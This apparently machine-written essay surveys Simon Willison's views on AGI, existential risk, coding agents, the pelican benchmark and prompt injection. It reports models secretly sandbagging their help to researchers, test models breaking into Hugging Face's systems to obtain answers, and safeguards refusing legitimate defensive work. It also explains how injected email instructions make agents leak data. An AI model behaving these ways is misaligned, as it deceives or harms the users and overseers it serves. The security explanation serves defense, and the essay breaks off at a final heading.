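# Simon Willison on AGI and existential risk from AI

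## What has Simon Willison said about AGI?

Simon Willison is a software developer who lives in Half Moon Bay, California, and writes a widely read independent blog about large language models. He co-created Django, a Python framework for building websites. His main project now is Datasette, an open-source tool for exploring and publishing data, which he builds with newsrooms in mind. He has blogged since 2002 and co-founded Lanyrd, a start-up that Eventbrite later bought, according to the biography in Heavybit's *Ep. #9, The AI Coding Paradigm Shift with Simon Willison*.

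Willison is independent of the AI laboratories but earns money from the subject. In May 2025, as a guest on Heavybit's *Ep. #39, Simon Willison*, he advertised a monthly email digest for people who sponsor him at $10 a month, and consulting calls about what he has learned. He also hopes to turn Datasette, which has some AI features, into a company. He therefore gains if language models are useful, but has no obvious stake in whether anyone builds artificial general intelligence.

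A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on large amounts of text to predict and generate text; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. In *Simon Willison on technical and practical applications of ChatGPT and AI*, Willison described an LLM to the podcast host Matthew Sheffield (2023) as the word suggestion feature on a phone keyboard at an enormously larger scale. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term, often used for AI that can do almost any intellectual job a person can. Superintelligence, or ASI, means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. An existential risk threatens to end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects.

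jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* points out that the leading laboratories have all informally named AGI as their goal without much agreement on what it is. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, lists some of the disagreements, such as whether the system must match people or exceed them, and whether it must do so at all tasks or only cognitive ones. Some definitions are based on economically valuable work, others on learning new things as efficiently as a human does. Willison has used more than one definition, and his view of AGI depends a good deal on which one he is considering.

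### "Science fiction", with a flicker of doubt

Sheffield interviewed Willison on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Late in the interview, they turned to the debate over how close AGI was. Sheffield asked first about the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a person exchanging typed messages with it cannot tell it from a human. Willison thought the test was more or less obsolete. He said some programs had been passing it for a few years, depending on how strictly one applied it, and that simple tricks helped a lot.

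He then told Sheffield that he had been "generally unexcited by the AGI side of things" because it still felt like science fiction. He cared about what existing systems could do and which interesting problems people could solve with them.

Willison described a general intelligence as a program that can solve effectively any problem a human can. He guessed that a language model would make up perhaps 10% of such a system. In his view, nobody had yet worked out the rest, which included setting goals, critical analysis, some model of how the world works, and a way to tell truth from fiction.

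He had held that view "until recently", but was no longer sure of it. GPT-4 could handle problems that GPT-3 could not, and people whose opinions he respected were getting nervous. He admitted to a "little, tiny flicker of doubt" and thought a powerful enough language model might suffice by itself. In the nightmare version, two such models teach each other and progress accelerates until people get left behind. This is probably the closest he has come to discussing existential risk in a remark about AGI, and he still mostly thought of it as science fiction. He was uninterested in AGI and doubted one technical route to it, but he did not argue that a general intelligence would be safe or that nobody could build one.

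In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within days. OpenAI had a non-profit parent whose charter was supposed to keep AGI serving humanity, out of the control of any single corporation. Explaining this on a journalism podcast, Willison (2023), in *I’m on the Newsroom Robots podcast, with thoughts on the OpenAI board*, referred to "this mystical AGI" and then moved on to how the board worked. Its members had fought for years. They could not agree on replacements for people who left, so the board had shrunk to six, and four votes were enough to set off the crisis.

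Willison took the non-profit's purpose seriously. He thought the biggest blow to OpenAI's reputation came when 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which undercut the idea that the company existed to keep a powerful technology out of corporate hands. His complaint was about who controls the technology, and it holds whether or not AGI is ever built.

### The January 2025 prediction

Willison's fullest written passage on AGI is in a post dated 10 January 2025, which he files under the tag "predictions" (Willison, 2026). The post records his predictions for Oxide and Friends, a technology podcast that asks guests each January what will happen in one, three and six years. He had never published a forecast before. He opens by saying that forecasting AI several years out is "completely absurd", since he cannot say what will happen next week.

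Willison offered two alternative outcomes for the six-year mark. In the optimistic one, artists would learn to make great work with generative tools. He titled the pessimistic one "AGI/ASI causes mass civil unrest".

Willison wrote that the term AGI is "constantly being redefined". As an example, he cited a then-recent report by The Information, a technology news site, that Microsoft and OpenAI were defining AGI as a system able to generate $100 billion in profit. The example is a good one because a company could reach that figure with a very popular product that replaces few workers, while a system able to do most human work might miss it if competition drove prices down.

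For the sake of argument, Willison defined AGI as the point at which AI can perform almost any job now reserved for humans. He reasoned that if machines did most jobs, most people would lose the income those jobs provided. The usual proposed remedy is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and Altman had backed an experiment with one. But Willison objected that the United States has not managed universal healthcare, and he had "huge trouble imagining" an economy that worked for the majority under those conditions. If AGI in this sense has arrived by 2031, he expects "extraordinarily bad economic outcomes and mass civil unrest."

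Willison predicted what would follow if AGI arrived by 2031, but he gave no probability that it would. The heading leaves out this condition. It also mentions ASI, but he makes no separate argument about it. The harm he describes is economic and political, and far less severe than extinction.

Willison's argument has two weaknesses. First, he moves without comment from AI being able to do a job to AI actually doing it, but firms take time to reorganise, and law or custom may reserve some work for people. Second, the argument depends almost entirely on American politics. A country with a stronger welfare state might manage the same shock better, and a shock of that size might change what American voters will support. Neither weakness refutes his fairly modest prediction that mass automation would go badly without a plan for incomes, and he sees no such plan.

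Willison's own utopia is "tools that augment existing humans". He thought LLMs had been such tools so far, and he wanted them to keep improving so that people could take on more ambitious work. If some version of AGI led there, he added, "I'm all for it." He objects to replacing people, but he does not assume that AGI must do that. He closed the post under the heading "My total lack of conviction", writing that "my confidence in my ability to predict the future is almost non-existent".

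### Whom to believe

Willison explained his reasons in two podcast interviews in mid-2025. On Heavybit, the host, Rachel Chalmers, asked him what the world would look like in five years if he were emperor of the solar system. He answered that everyone would have equal access to the best AI tools. "I don't want human replacements. I want human augmentation." As a programmer, he felt he was already living in that utopia, because tasks that once took two days now took two to four hours and had become worth doing. He imagined that each person would pick two or three specialities, get very good at them with AI's help and trade the results with other people. If "the AGI people" got their way, he said, AI would do all the valuable knowledge work and everyone would live on a basic income or something like it. He did not think they had worked out what would happen after that.

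He was blunter with Corey Quinn in the *Screaming in the Cloud* episode *AI's Security Crisis*. He used a definition he attributed to OpenAI: AI that does any economically valuable knowledge work better than you can. He described the company's pitch as a claim that its potential market is the salary of everyone who works, and said he couldn't see why it found that attractive. He asked how the economy would work at that point. He repeated the comparison with American healthcare and also mentioned *WALL-E*, the film in which idle humans drift about in floating chairs. "I am basically hoping that doesn't happen," he said.

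He then pointed out that the people best equipped to judge whether AGI is coming work for AI labs, whose valuations depend on it coming. He doesn't trust them because they are "financially incentivized to hype it", and he ended by asking how anyone can work out how likely it is. This difficulty partly explains why he so seldom forecasts AGI.

A financial motive to exaggerate is a fair reason for caution, because it makes a laboratory's announcement weaker evidence. But it does not make AGI less likely, and it does not apply to academics, or to former employees who have given up their shares. Willison did not claim otherwise. When Quinn guessed, "based upon nothing more than vibes", that capabilities would level off for the foreseeable future, Willison did not address this and talked instead about software engineering. He thought it was among the professions most exposed to these tools, and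 explained why he felt less afraid for his own job the longer he used them.

Willison's reasons for unease about AGI changed between 2023 and 2025. When he spoke to Sheffield, he mostly doubted that a language model could achieve AGI. By 2025 he was asking who would want it and who could be trusted to predict when it would arrive.

### Does he avoid the term?

Willison does use the term "AGI". In the January 2025 post, he introduces it in quotation marks, alongside "agents", and then uses it without them. Willison (2026) headlined a newsletter issue "DeepSeek v4, and the end of the OpenAI/Microsoft AGI clause". He also uses the term fairly freely when an interviewer brings it up.

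Willison rarely raises the subject of AGI himself, or comments when others do. In October 2025 he linked to a long interview with Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, in a post that kept the interview's title, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025). His opening comment was about what Karpathy means by "agents", which differed from the meaning Willison prefers. He has also shared remarks by François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark. On 7 January 2026 he posted an extract from an essay by the novelist Robin Sloan that begins "AGI is here!" (Willison, 2026). Sloan argues that the important word is "general", because earlier landmark systems such as AlphaGo each had one purpose, while language models opened up a vast range of them. Willison added no comment. Posting the extract shows that he found it worth reading, but doesn't amount to his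 own declaration that AGI has arrived.

Willison (2026) keeps a list of his podcast appearances on his blog, and the entries since late 2023 mention AGI twice, both times in other people's words. One is the title of a Latent Space episode, "AGI is Being Achieved Incrementally". The other is the phrase "AGI skepticism", in a blurb he pasted in for the Quinn interview. That phrase poorly describes what he said in the interview. He hoped AGI would not happen and distrusted the people promoting it, but he did not say that it was impossible or far off.

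A day after the Sloan extract, Willison published his next set of forecasts for Oxide and Friends, over the same three horizons, and did not mention AGI in them. The closest he came was asking how coding agents, LLM systems that write, run and correct code, would affect programmers. They were making software far cheaper to produce, which could wreck programmers' incomes or increase demand enough to make their skills worth more. He expected to know which within three years. The "existential dread" he mentions in that post is what programmers feel about their careers. For six years out, he predicted that nobody would be paid just to type code, but that software engineering would "still be an enormous career". He did not connect this to his earlier AGI forecast, but the two fit together awkwardly, since AGI as he had defined it a year earlier could do almost any human job, presumably including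 software engineering.

None of this amounts to a stated policy against using "AGI". If Willison had such a rule, he would probably have written it down, since he often writes about terminology. He has a "definitions" tag with 54 posts on what words and phrases mean (Willison, 2026), and in January 2024 he defended the broader term "artificial intelligence" against people who wanted it dropped. He has said that he isn't excited about AGI (2023), complained that its meaning keeps shifting, and said that he lacks confidence in forecasting (both January 2025). Those three remarks explain most of the pattern in how he treats the term.

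### What happened with "agent"

Willison has changed his mind about a word before. In January 2025 he grouped "agents" with "AGI" as terms that people kept redefining, and he was scathing about "agents". He wrote that a dozen people asked to define an agent would give a dozen slightly different answers. Much as he did with AGI, he chose one meaning so that he had something to predict. He used the "travel agent" sense, an assistant that acts semi-autonomously on your behalf. He expected such agents to fail that year because models were unreliable and, worse, gullible. A model given a credit card might buy from the first website that claimed to have the best bargain.

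Even then he made an exception for two kinds of agent, coding assistants and research assistants, "because they're proven to work already". Coding assistants write code, run it, read the error messages and try again. Research assistants run a series of searches and assemble a report.

In September 2025 Willison accepted the word "agent", because enough people who build with LLMs had settled on a meaning he could use: an LLM that runs tools in a loop to reach a goal. In October he accepted 2025 as the year of agents. In his review of the year, excerpted in *Archive Index*, he made the condition explicit, writing that if agents are LLM systems that do useful work through tool calls over multiple steps, "then agents are here".

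Willison was satisfied with a definition of "agent" that a large group of practitioners shared, that anyone could check a given system against, and that had working examples, even if not everyone agreed with it. The day after he accepted that it was the year of agents, he wrote about Karpathy, who thought an agent should be something like an employee or intern you would hire, and that this would take more like a decade. Willison noted the difference and kept his own definition.

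AGI would not easily meet the first two. The usable definition of an agent describes how a system is built, so a programmer can check for tools, a loop and a goal. Most definitions of AGI instead describe what a system could achieve across a whole economy. To apply the one Willison adopted in January 2025, somebody would have to decide which jobs count, how well the machine must do them and how much human supervision is allowed. Toner's questions suggest that people would disagree on these points.

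Sloan's version comes closer to passing. It requires only that a system be general where earlier ones had a single purpose, which anyone can check in an afternoon, and people already have examples on their phones. But if "AGI" covers every capable chatbot, it is not much use for describing what the laboratories say they are still trying to build, or a machine that takes almost everyone's job. People who use "AGI" in the stronger sense would need another term. Willison could adopt the modest meaning of "agent" and leave the travel-agent sense for later, but the consequences of AGI that worried him in January 2025 all involve the stronger meaning.

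## What does he write about instead?

Willison mostly writes about AI systems that people can already use. The November 2026 posts on his tag page *2,045 posts tagged “llms”* (Willison, 2026) are a fair sample. They cover the confusing prices of Google's Gemini 4 models, a new design from a Chinese laboratory, and a charting plugin he built for Datasette, starting from a prototype written by Claude. When a model comes out, he tries it on a task, publishes the result and says what has begun to work.

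### A pelican on a bicycle

Since October 2024 Willison has been giving new models the same instruction: "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle." An SVG is an image file made of text that describes each shape by its coordinates. A language model can write one, but it has to place the wheels, pedals and beak by choosing numbers. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026), his notes to a conference talk, Willison says the task is hard because pelicans and bicycles are both difficult to draw, and pelicans can't ride bicycles.

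He posts the drawings, often with how long they took and what they cost. One drawing under his *pelican-riding-a-bicycle* tag (2026), by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, took just over four minutes and cost about 11 cents. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, drew a good frame and a nice beak but put both of the bird's legs on the same side of the bicycle. He also compares drawings made at different settings for how much the model reasons before answering, which gives buyers a rough idea of what paying more gets them on this task. In November, Willison found that Gemini 4 Hydrogen's drawing cost 4 cents on one setting and 24 cents on the next one up. The 24-cent drawing could compete with a more expensive model's.

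Willison calls his pelican test "probably the world's stupidest benchmark" and says people can learn only so much from it. It covers one narrow skill, and he judges the results by eye. In a post comparing two new models (2026), he explained that he had always meant it as a joke about how absurd it is to compare models. Oddly, more useful models had mostly drawn better pelicans. That pattern broke on 16 April 2026, when a compressed 21-gigabyte model from Alibaba, running on his laptop, drew a better pelican than Claude Opus 4.7, which got the bicycle frame wrong twice. The Alibaba model also drew a better flamingo riding a unicycle, one of the spare tests he keeps secret. He very much doubted that it was the more useful model.

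Readers often ask whether AI labs train their models on his test. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025), Willison answered that they would get caught, because he would try a suspiciously good model on other animals and vehicles. Dylan Castillo later ran this check systematically, and Willison described the results in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (2026). Castillo paired eight animals with six vehicles and ran each of the 48 prompts three times through seven models, then scored the 1,008 drawings with help from two other models. The models drew pelicans no better than other animals and bicycles no better than other vehicles. No lab did significantly better on pelicans riding bicycles than its other drawings predicted.

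Castillo's method would detect a laboratory that had trained its model specifically to draw pelicans, but not one that had worked on SVG drawing in general, since all 48 combinations would improve together. Willison knows of one such case at Google, where staff have invested in SVG and boasted about their pelicans. A good pelican from Gemini is therefore weaker evidence of general ability. Willison also uses other measures, and often reports a model's price and its score from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in the same posts.

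### Three inflection points

Willison's larger judgements are about when a kind of task becomes practical. In the conference notes, he says that most new models are small improvements on the last, but occasionally one "crosses an invisible line" and something that didn't really work starts working. Willison (2026) named three such moments in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*.

He dates the first to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released its GPT-5.1 models. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was nine months old by then, but he had not used it every day because he had to correct it too often for it to save much time. With the new model, the default result was generally right, and using the agent was clearly faster than solving the problem himself.

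The second came in June and July 2026 with Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of a model that Anthropic had called too dangerous to release. It gave him the idea of "Fable class" models, which can solve a problem "with brute force" if someone can define a goal and provide the necessary tools. When he asked Fable 5 to help with a display glitch in the Safari browser, it built its own way of taking screenshots and set up a small server to log what the page was doing. In November, something was beeping in a room full of boxes, and he gave Opus 5.5, and then Fable 5.2, access to five microphones in the room. They located the source to within about 40 centimetres.

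The third, in September and October 2026, concerned 3D modelling and games. In August, Fable 5 had built him a game about a raccoon heist that looked like a game but played really poorly. An OpenAI model did better, but its game was dull after 90 seconds. Willison was somewhat relieved, and in a talk that September he suggested that designing fun games was still a job for humans. Then he told Opus 5.5 that a strategy game it had made wasn't fun enough. It spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing the game, and he found the new version deeply entertaining. *The October inflection point for vibe game development* (2026) describes four games he made without looking at the code and enjoyed playing. One, a spot-the-difference puzzle with trees, took a single prompt. He added that he had not made an exhaustive study.

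He was still deciding whether Fable 5.2 marked a fourth point. With its help he had put out eight releases of Datasette and his command-line tool, LLM, in three weeks. He thought that if it did count, it would be because it can build any software a person can imagine and clearly describe. He called this "a wild thing to say" but said it matched his experience.

The word "AGI" does not appear in the post. Willison doesn't need it because his claims are about tasks and conditions. With "Fable class", a person chooses the goal and supplies the tools, and anyone with a problem and a subscription can try it. It does not require deciding whether the model could do most human jobs, which AGI in his January 2025 sense would.

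The category is still loosely defined. Willison does not say how many problems a model must solve to qualify, and he includes models based on his impression of them, writing that GPT-6 Astra "got there for me too" and that Gemini 4 Neon "may count as well". The dates also reflect one experienced programmer's view. None of the three inflection points concerns mathematics, although four days earlier Willison had posted an extract from the mathematician Levent Alpöge's account of proving the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. A mathematician would probably choose different inflection points.

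### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Among the harms he covers, Willison is most closely associated with prompt injection, a term he coined. In this attack, a model reads text that contains instructions and follows them against its user's interest. He named it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also works by mixing trusted and untrusted text. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to produce something its maker has forbidden. He says developers who confuse the two tend to ignore prompt injection because they don't much mind if a model embarrasses the company that made it.

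In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison wrote that prompt injection can be used to steal data from an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Suppose an email assistant can read its owner's inbox and files and can send messages. A stranger emails the owner, and part of the message tells the assistant to forward a private document. The model receives the owner's request and the stranger's email as one run of text and cannot reliably separate the owner's instructions from the stranger's, so it may forward the document.

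Taking away any one of the three elements prevents this:

- Without private data, the assistant might obey the stranger but would have nothing worth sending. An assistant that handled only a public enquiries address would be in this position.
- Without untrusted content, the stranger's words never reach it. It could work on notes that the owner had written, for example.
- Without a way to send information out, it could still prepare a reply containing the document, but the reply would stay on the owner's machine. The restriction has to cover every tool that can contact the outside world, not only email.

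None of these measures depends on the model noticing that something is wrong. Willison distrusts commercial filters because they depend on detecting attacks. He says vendors typically advertise catching about 95% of attacks, which in web security is "very much a failing grade". An attacker can reword a message in endless ways and needs only one version to get through. He admits that nobody yet knows a completely reliable way to prevent the attack.

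The evidence for the weakness is good. By June 2025 Willison could list cases that researchers had reported in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, Slack and others, going back to April 2023. The companies had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by removing the third element, the route by which data could leave. But a user who connects tools from several suppliers can recreate the combination, and no single company is in a position to prevent that. His tag page *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (2026) shows that Willison was still applying the idea to new products in the second half of 2026.

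He advises ordinary users to avoid the combination entirely. That means giving up much of what people want from an assistant, because they want it to read their mail, look things up and act on what it finds. The rule also protects only against theft, so an assistant that cannot send anything might still delete messages because a stranger told it to.

### Getting away with it

Willison had been worrying that nobody would care about prompt injection until it caused real economic damage in public. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), he took up security researcher Johann Rehberger's explanation of why companies keep building products with this well-known weakness. "Normalization of deviance" is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's phrase for what happens when an organisation relaxes a safety rule, nothing bad follows, and the relaxed rule becomes normal practice. Some accounts partly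 blame this pattern for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

Rehberger argues that companies are doing the same with language models. They let a model's unreliable output trigger consequential actions, and most of the time it goes well. They then become less careful or drop the human check because "it worked last time". They come to treat the lack of a successful attack as proof that the system is secure.

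This argument is persuasive here because researchers have independently shown that the flaw exists, so a quiet year may only mean that few criminals have bothered to use it. Without that evidence, the same argument could explain away any good safety record, even though a long run without accidents is some evidence of safety. Willison had expected a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents in 2026, but by September he was saying that it "hasn't really played out".

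According to Random Chaos' *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, which summarises one of his posts, Willison no longer reviews every line that coding agents write for him, even in production systems. He compares this to relying on a service run by another team at the same company, which a programmer inspects only when something breaks. He also says the practice risks normalising deviance.

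### Slop, training data and jobs

Willison's other complaints are often about manners. In a March 2026 guide for programmers, filed under his *ai-ethics* tag (2026), he tells them not to submit code for review that they haven't reviewed themselves. Someone who sends colleagues a thousand lines from an agent without checking that they work, he says, is handing the real job to other people, who "could have prompted an agent themselves". He asks for small changes, an explanation of their purpose and some sign of effort, such as notes on manual testing or a video of the feature working. This advice is slightly at odds with the fact that he leaves some code unread himself. The two are compatible if thorough testing can replace some reading, but a colleague has to trust that the testing happened.

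He applies much the same standard to prose. He calls the banal comments that bots leave under Twitter posts "slop", a common word for AI output that nobody wanted or checked. On his blog, he writes any text that expresses an opinion or uses "I" himself, though he lets a model proofread it.

His 2026 posts on training data are more about books and code than about pictures. In August, on the page *348 posts tagged “ai-ethics”* (2026), Willison praised an investigation by the news site 404 Media into anonymous bulk orders for second-hand books. A bookseller hid a tracking device in an order of around 1,000 books, and the device turned up at an Amazon facility in Las Vegas that destroys books as it scans them. A sale like this pays the bookseller, but the author gets no money and isn't asked for permission.

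He doesn't always side with the original author. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects a text file's character encoding, used Claude to rewrite it and released the result under a more permissive licence. Chardet's creator, Mark Pilgrim, objected that the maintainer had no right to change the licence. A plagiarism checker found at most 1.29% similarity with the previous version. But the maintainer had worked on the old code for over a decade, and Anthropic had very likely trained Claude on it. Willison leaned towards thinking the rewrite was legitimate but found the arguments on both sides entirely credible.

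He also writes about what AI is doing to programmers, including himself. He and the hosts of Oxide and Friends coined the name "Deep Blue", after the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, for the listlessness, shading into dread, that programmers feel when a machine can do what they spent years learning. Willison's account, under his *deep-blue* tag (2026), begins in early 2023, when he gave ChatGPT a file of San Francisco police reports with hundreds of thousands of rows. With a couple of prompts, it did all the data cleaning and analysis he had planned to build into Datasette over the next few years. He was delighted for journalists, but wondered "what was I even for?" Some of his peers have since accused him of harming their careers by showing people how well these tools work.

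Whether they are right depends partly on the Jevons paradox. In the nineteenth century the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal, because people found so many new uses for cheaper power. Cheaper code might likewise increase the demand for software, the better of the two outcomes in Willison's January 2026 forecasts. That would help programmers only if each new piece of software still needed some of their time. The software writer Laurie Voss, whom Willison quoted in September 2026, thinks it will, because somebody must find out what people want and define it precisely for every new product.

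Willison is fairly hopeful. In a comment that month, which he reposted on the page *14 posts tagged “deep-blue”* (2026), he wrote that many people, himself included, had come through this crisis. Turning an exact specification into decent code is no longer a rare skill, but experienced engineers can get far more out of the tools than beginners can. But in November, Willison revisited his earlier prediction that mid-career engineers would have the most trouble, and thought it might be juniors instead.

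Willison can explain how each of these harms happens and who suffers it, such as the owner of an inbox, a colleague who has to check a thousand lines of code, or an author whose book was scanned. A developer can also act on the security problems and the unreviewed code the same day, by removing a capability from an agent or testing a change before sending it. Developers can do less about training data and jobs. They can choose not to use a model but can't remove a book from it, and learning the new tools, as Willison recommends, gives them no control over the demand for programmers.

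## How does he differ from writers focused on existential risk?

Writers focused on existential risk ask what happens when coding agents like the ones Willison uses every day take over the work of building AI. AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments. In their view, the models will soon do all AI research, and each generation will help build a more capable one, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Because software can run around the clock in thousands of copies, superintelligence could follow within a few years, or even months.

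Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour they like, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Writers focused on existential risk therefore argue that the finished system may pursue something that merely coincided with the reward. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off or altering it. A system far more capable than its makers might hide its aims until nobody could intervene to correct the mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider extinction the expected result, and titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Others think the chance of extinction is much smaller but still far too high to ignore.

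Some AI companies share part of the worry. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, that full recursive self-improvement "might increase the risks of humans losing control over AI systems". It wanted the world to have the option to slow or briefly pause frontier development. Scientific American pointed out that this would be hard because rival companies and several governments would have to accept the same limits at the same time, and no treaty obliges them to.

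Each step in the argument could fail separately. Experiments need chips and time, however good the researchers are, so automating research might speed it up only modestly. Developers might also learn to reliably train systems to have the intended goals, or to catch a badly trained system before it does serious harm.

### What he has said about it

Willison has expressed doubt about the first step, recursive self-improvement, and said very little about the rest. Four posts carry his "recursive-self-improvement" tag, all from June 2026 or later. In the earliest, he objected to a passage in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had made Fable give less effective help to people working on frontier models, without telling them, because recent models could speed up their own development. He wrote that the justification "still feels pretty science-fiction to me". He was "not at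 all keen" on a model that silently corrupted its answers to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. Willison called that good news but thought it would be "a whole lot better" if the company dropped this category of refusals. He opposed this one measure for slowing AI research partly because a company had secretly imposed it on other people. He did not say what he thought of a pause that would bind every laboratory, including Anthropic.

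On 10 June, the day of his first objection, Willison also posted a proposal by Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher and teacher. Howard suggested that the laboratory with the best model should stop using it for frontier research while letting everyone else have it, but added that he did not personally want to slow anything down. Willison made no comment, so the post does not show whether he shares either opinion.

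In September, when OpenAI published two pieces that discussed recursive self-improvement, or RSI, Willison said of the term, "I think it's their new AGI". One of the pieces did not spell out the abbreviation. He was more interested in a chart of what OpenAI's median researcher spent each day on coding agents, which rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guessed that the steepest part of the rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. In November he quoted a video for investors in which Anthropic said that its Mythos model had got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days. Adding support for a new kind of chip had previously taken dozens of engineers months. Willison's own comments were about Anthropic's use of several kinds of chip.

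Willison seems to treat both items as news about a changing profession and an unusual business. Someone worried about recursive self-improvement could cite them as signs that it has begun. They are suggestive, but spending on agents measures how much researchers use them, and adapting software to a new chip is engineering rather than discovery. Anthropic was also trying to sell shares, so it had a reason to impress investors.

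Willison does not reject the existential-risk case in these posts. He does not argue that AI cannot automate its own research, or that people could correct a superintelligence. He also does not use "science fiction" to mean "impossible", since six weeks later he applied the phrase to something that had just happened.

### His forecasting record

Existential-risk writers have to look several years ahead, an exercise Willison has called "completely absurd". He doesn't do it often. By the end of July 2026, his "predictions" tag had only eight posts, going back to 2008, and some of those quote other people (Willison, 2026). But he has made enough forecasts to check. He published most of the forecasts below in January 2025 and January 2026, and looked back at several in September 2026.

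| Made | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | General-purpose agents will disappoint within a year | Broadly right for the "travel agent" kind he had in mind |
| January 2025 | Coding and research agents will work | Right, although he chose them because they already worked |
| January 2025 | A film made with generative AI tools will win an Oscar by 2031 | By his own account, one had done so eight years before his deadline |
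| January 2026 | Within a year, nobody will be able to deny that LLMs write good code | "I think we're there now", he said in September |
| January 2026 | Within a year, the industry will solve sandboxing, the isolation of untrusted code from the rest of a computer | Not by September, though about 40 of 277 sessions at the conference where he spoke touched on sandboxing or agent security |
| January 2026 | A "Challenger disaster" for coding-agent security within a year | It had not happened as he predicted by September |
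| January 2026 | Someone will build a full web browser mostly with AI by 2029 | One developer and one agent had a basic browser working within three weeks |
| September 2026 | Designing a fun game is still a job for humans | Claude Opus 5.5 changed his mind within weeks |

Where Willison was wrong about what models could do, he nearly always expected too little. He had thought building a browser would take many agents and millions of lines of code, but a developer did it in three days with 20,000 lines. Willison promptly raised his forecast for 2029 to a browser good enough for everyday use. His longest-range prediction that month, that by 2032 nobody would be paid just to type code, was also modest, since he was already writing less than a tenth of his own code by hand. In September he called his predictions for the year "pretty unambitious".

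Willison's remark about games went out of date fastest. He gave the talk on 25 September, but Opus 5.5, the model that would prove him wrong, had come out on the 22nd, as he later noted. He wrote of game design in October, "I didn't think the models could do it."

Willison says that he predicts a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack every six months, and that each prediction has been wrong.

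This record is small, and Willison is the judge of much of it. He gives no probabilities, so nobody can check whether things he considers 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Still, the record offers some support for his habit of focusing on the present. If a man who tests new models for a living can be wrong about one released three days earlier, a detailed scenario for 2031 deserves considerable suspicion. Testing also corrected him quickly. He learned he was wrong about the browser within three weeks and about the games within about a month, whereas a reader of a six-year forecast may wait six years to find out whether it was right.

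But errors that run mostly in one direction are informative. Someone who keeps underestimating AI can adjust for it, and the adjustment makes the first steps of the existential-risk argument somewhat more plausible. Declining to forecast does not avoid the problem, because people still have to make decisions that take years to carry out. Without some view of the future, they will tend to plan for one much like the present, and in Willison's experience the present has been a poor guide to what later models can do.

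Broad measures of an AI model's performance are also easier to predict than its particular abilities. In April 2023 Willison posted a passage by the AI researcher Sam Bowman about scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Bowman wrote that these laws allow precise predictions of some "coarse-but-useful measures" of future models. Willison could have known that Opus 5.5 would be better than its predecessor without knowing that it could make a strategy game fun. Forecasters who expect AI to automate its own research also have to infer a particular ability from broad measures.

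Willison has repeatedly been wrong about when a prompt injection disaster would happen, but his advice to guard against one remains good because the weakness is real. Existential-risk writers can similarly argue that their warnings about superintelligence don't depend on naming the year. Their evidence is weaker, since nobody can demonstrate in advance that a superintelligence would escape correction. They would answer that this is why waiting for a demonstration is dangerous.

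### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics object to extinction warnings because legislators who spend time on superintelligence have less time for problems such as biased hiring software and leaked medical records. In March 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that the letter distracted from harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. An editorial in *Nature* that June made a similar complaint. Some also suspect that laboratories like extinction warnings because they make the product sound powerful.

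The usual reply is that a person who starts to worry about AI may worry about more than one thing, and that some measures, such as outside testing and compulsory incident reports, help with both kinds of harm.

The most direct evidence comes from three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi in 2025. They showed people headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits, then asked how worried they were. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more. This is evidence against a simple version of the crowding-out argument, but the experiments measured opinions shortly after people read a headline, and the critics also worry about research budgets, newspaper space and legislators' time. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in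 2024, is at least one counterexample to that broader worry, since it covers both present abuses, such as social scoring, and "systemic" risks from the most capable models.

Willison does not appear to have made the crowding-out argument. He shares the suspicion about marketing but doesn't treat it as enough to settle a question. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing with reduced safeguards had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), Willison counted 81 uses of the word "marketing" in one online discussion of the incident. He told the people who thought it was a stunt to "pull your heads out of the sand", since their theory now required Hugging Face to have taken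 part.

In that post, Willison complained that restrictions meant to make people safer might be making them less safe. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the safeguards blocked them because the models could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff had to use a Chinese open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Claude Fable 5 would not even proofread Willison's article. Those safeguards exist to prevent hacking rather than extinction, but anyone who wants to restrict powerful models for any reason has to deal with the same problem.

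### Claude Mythos and the runaway tests

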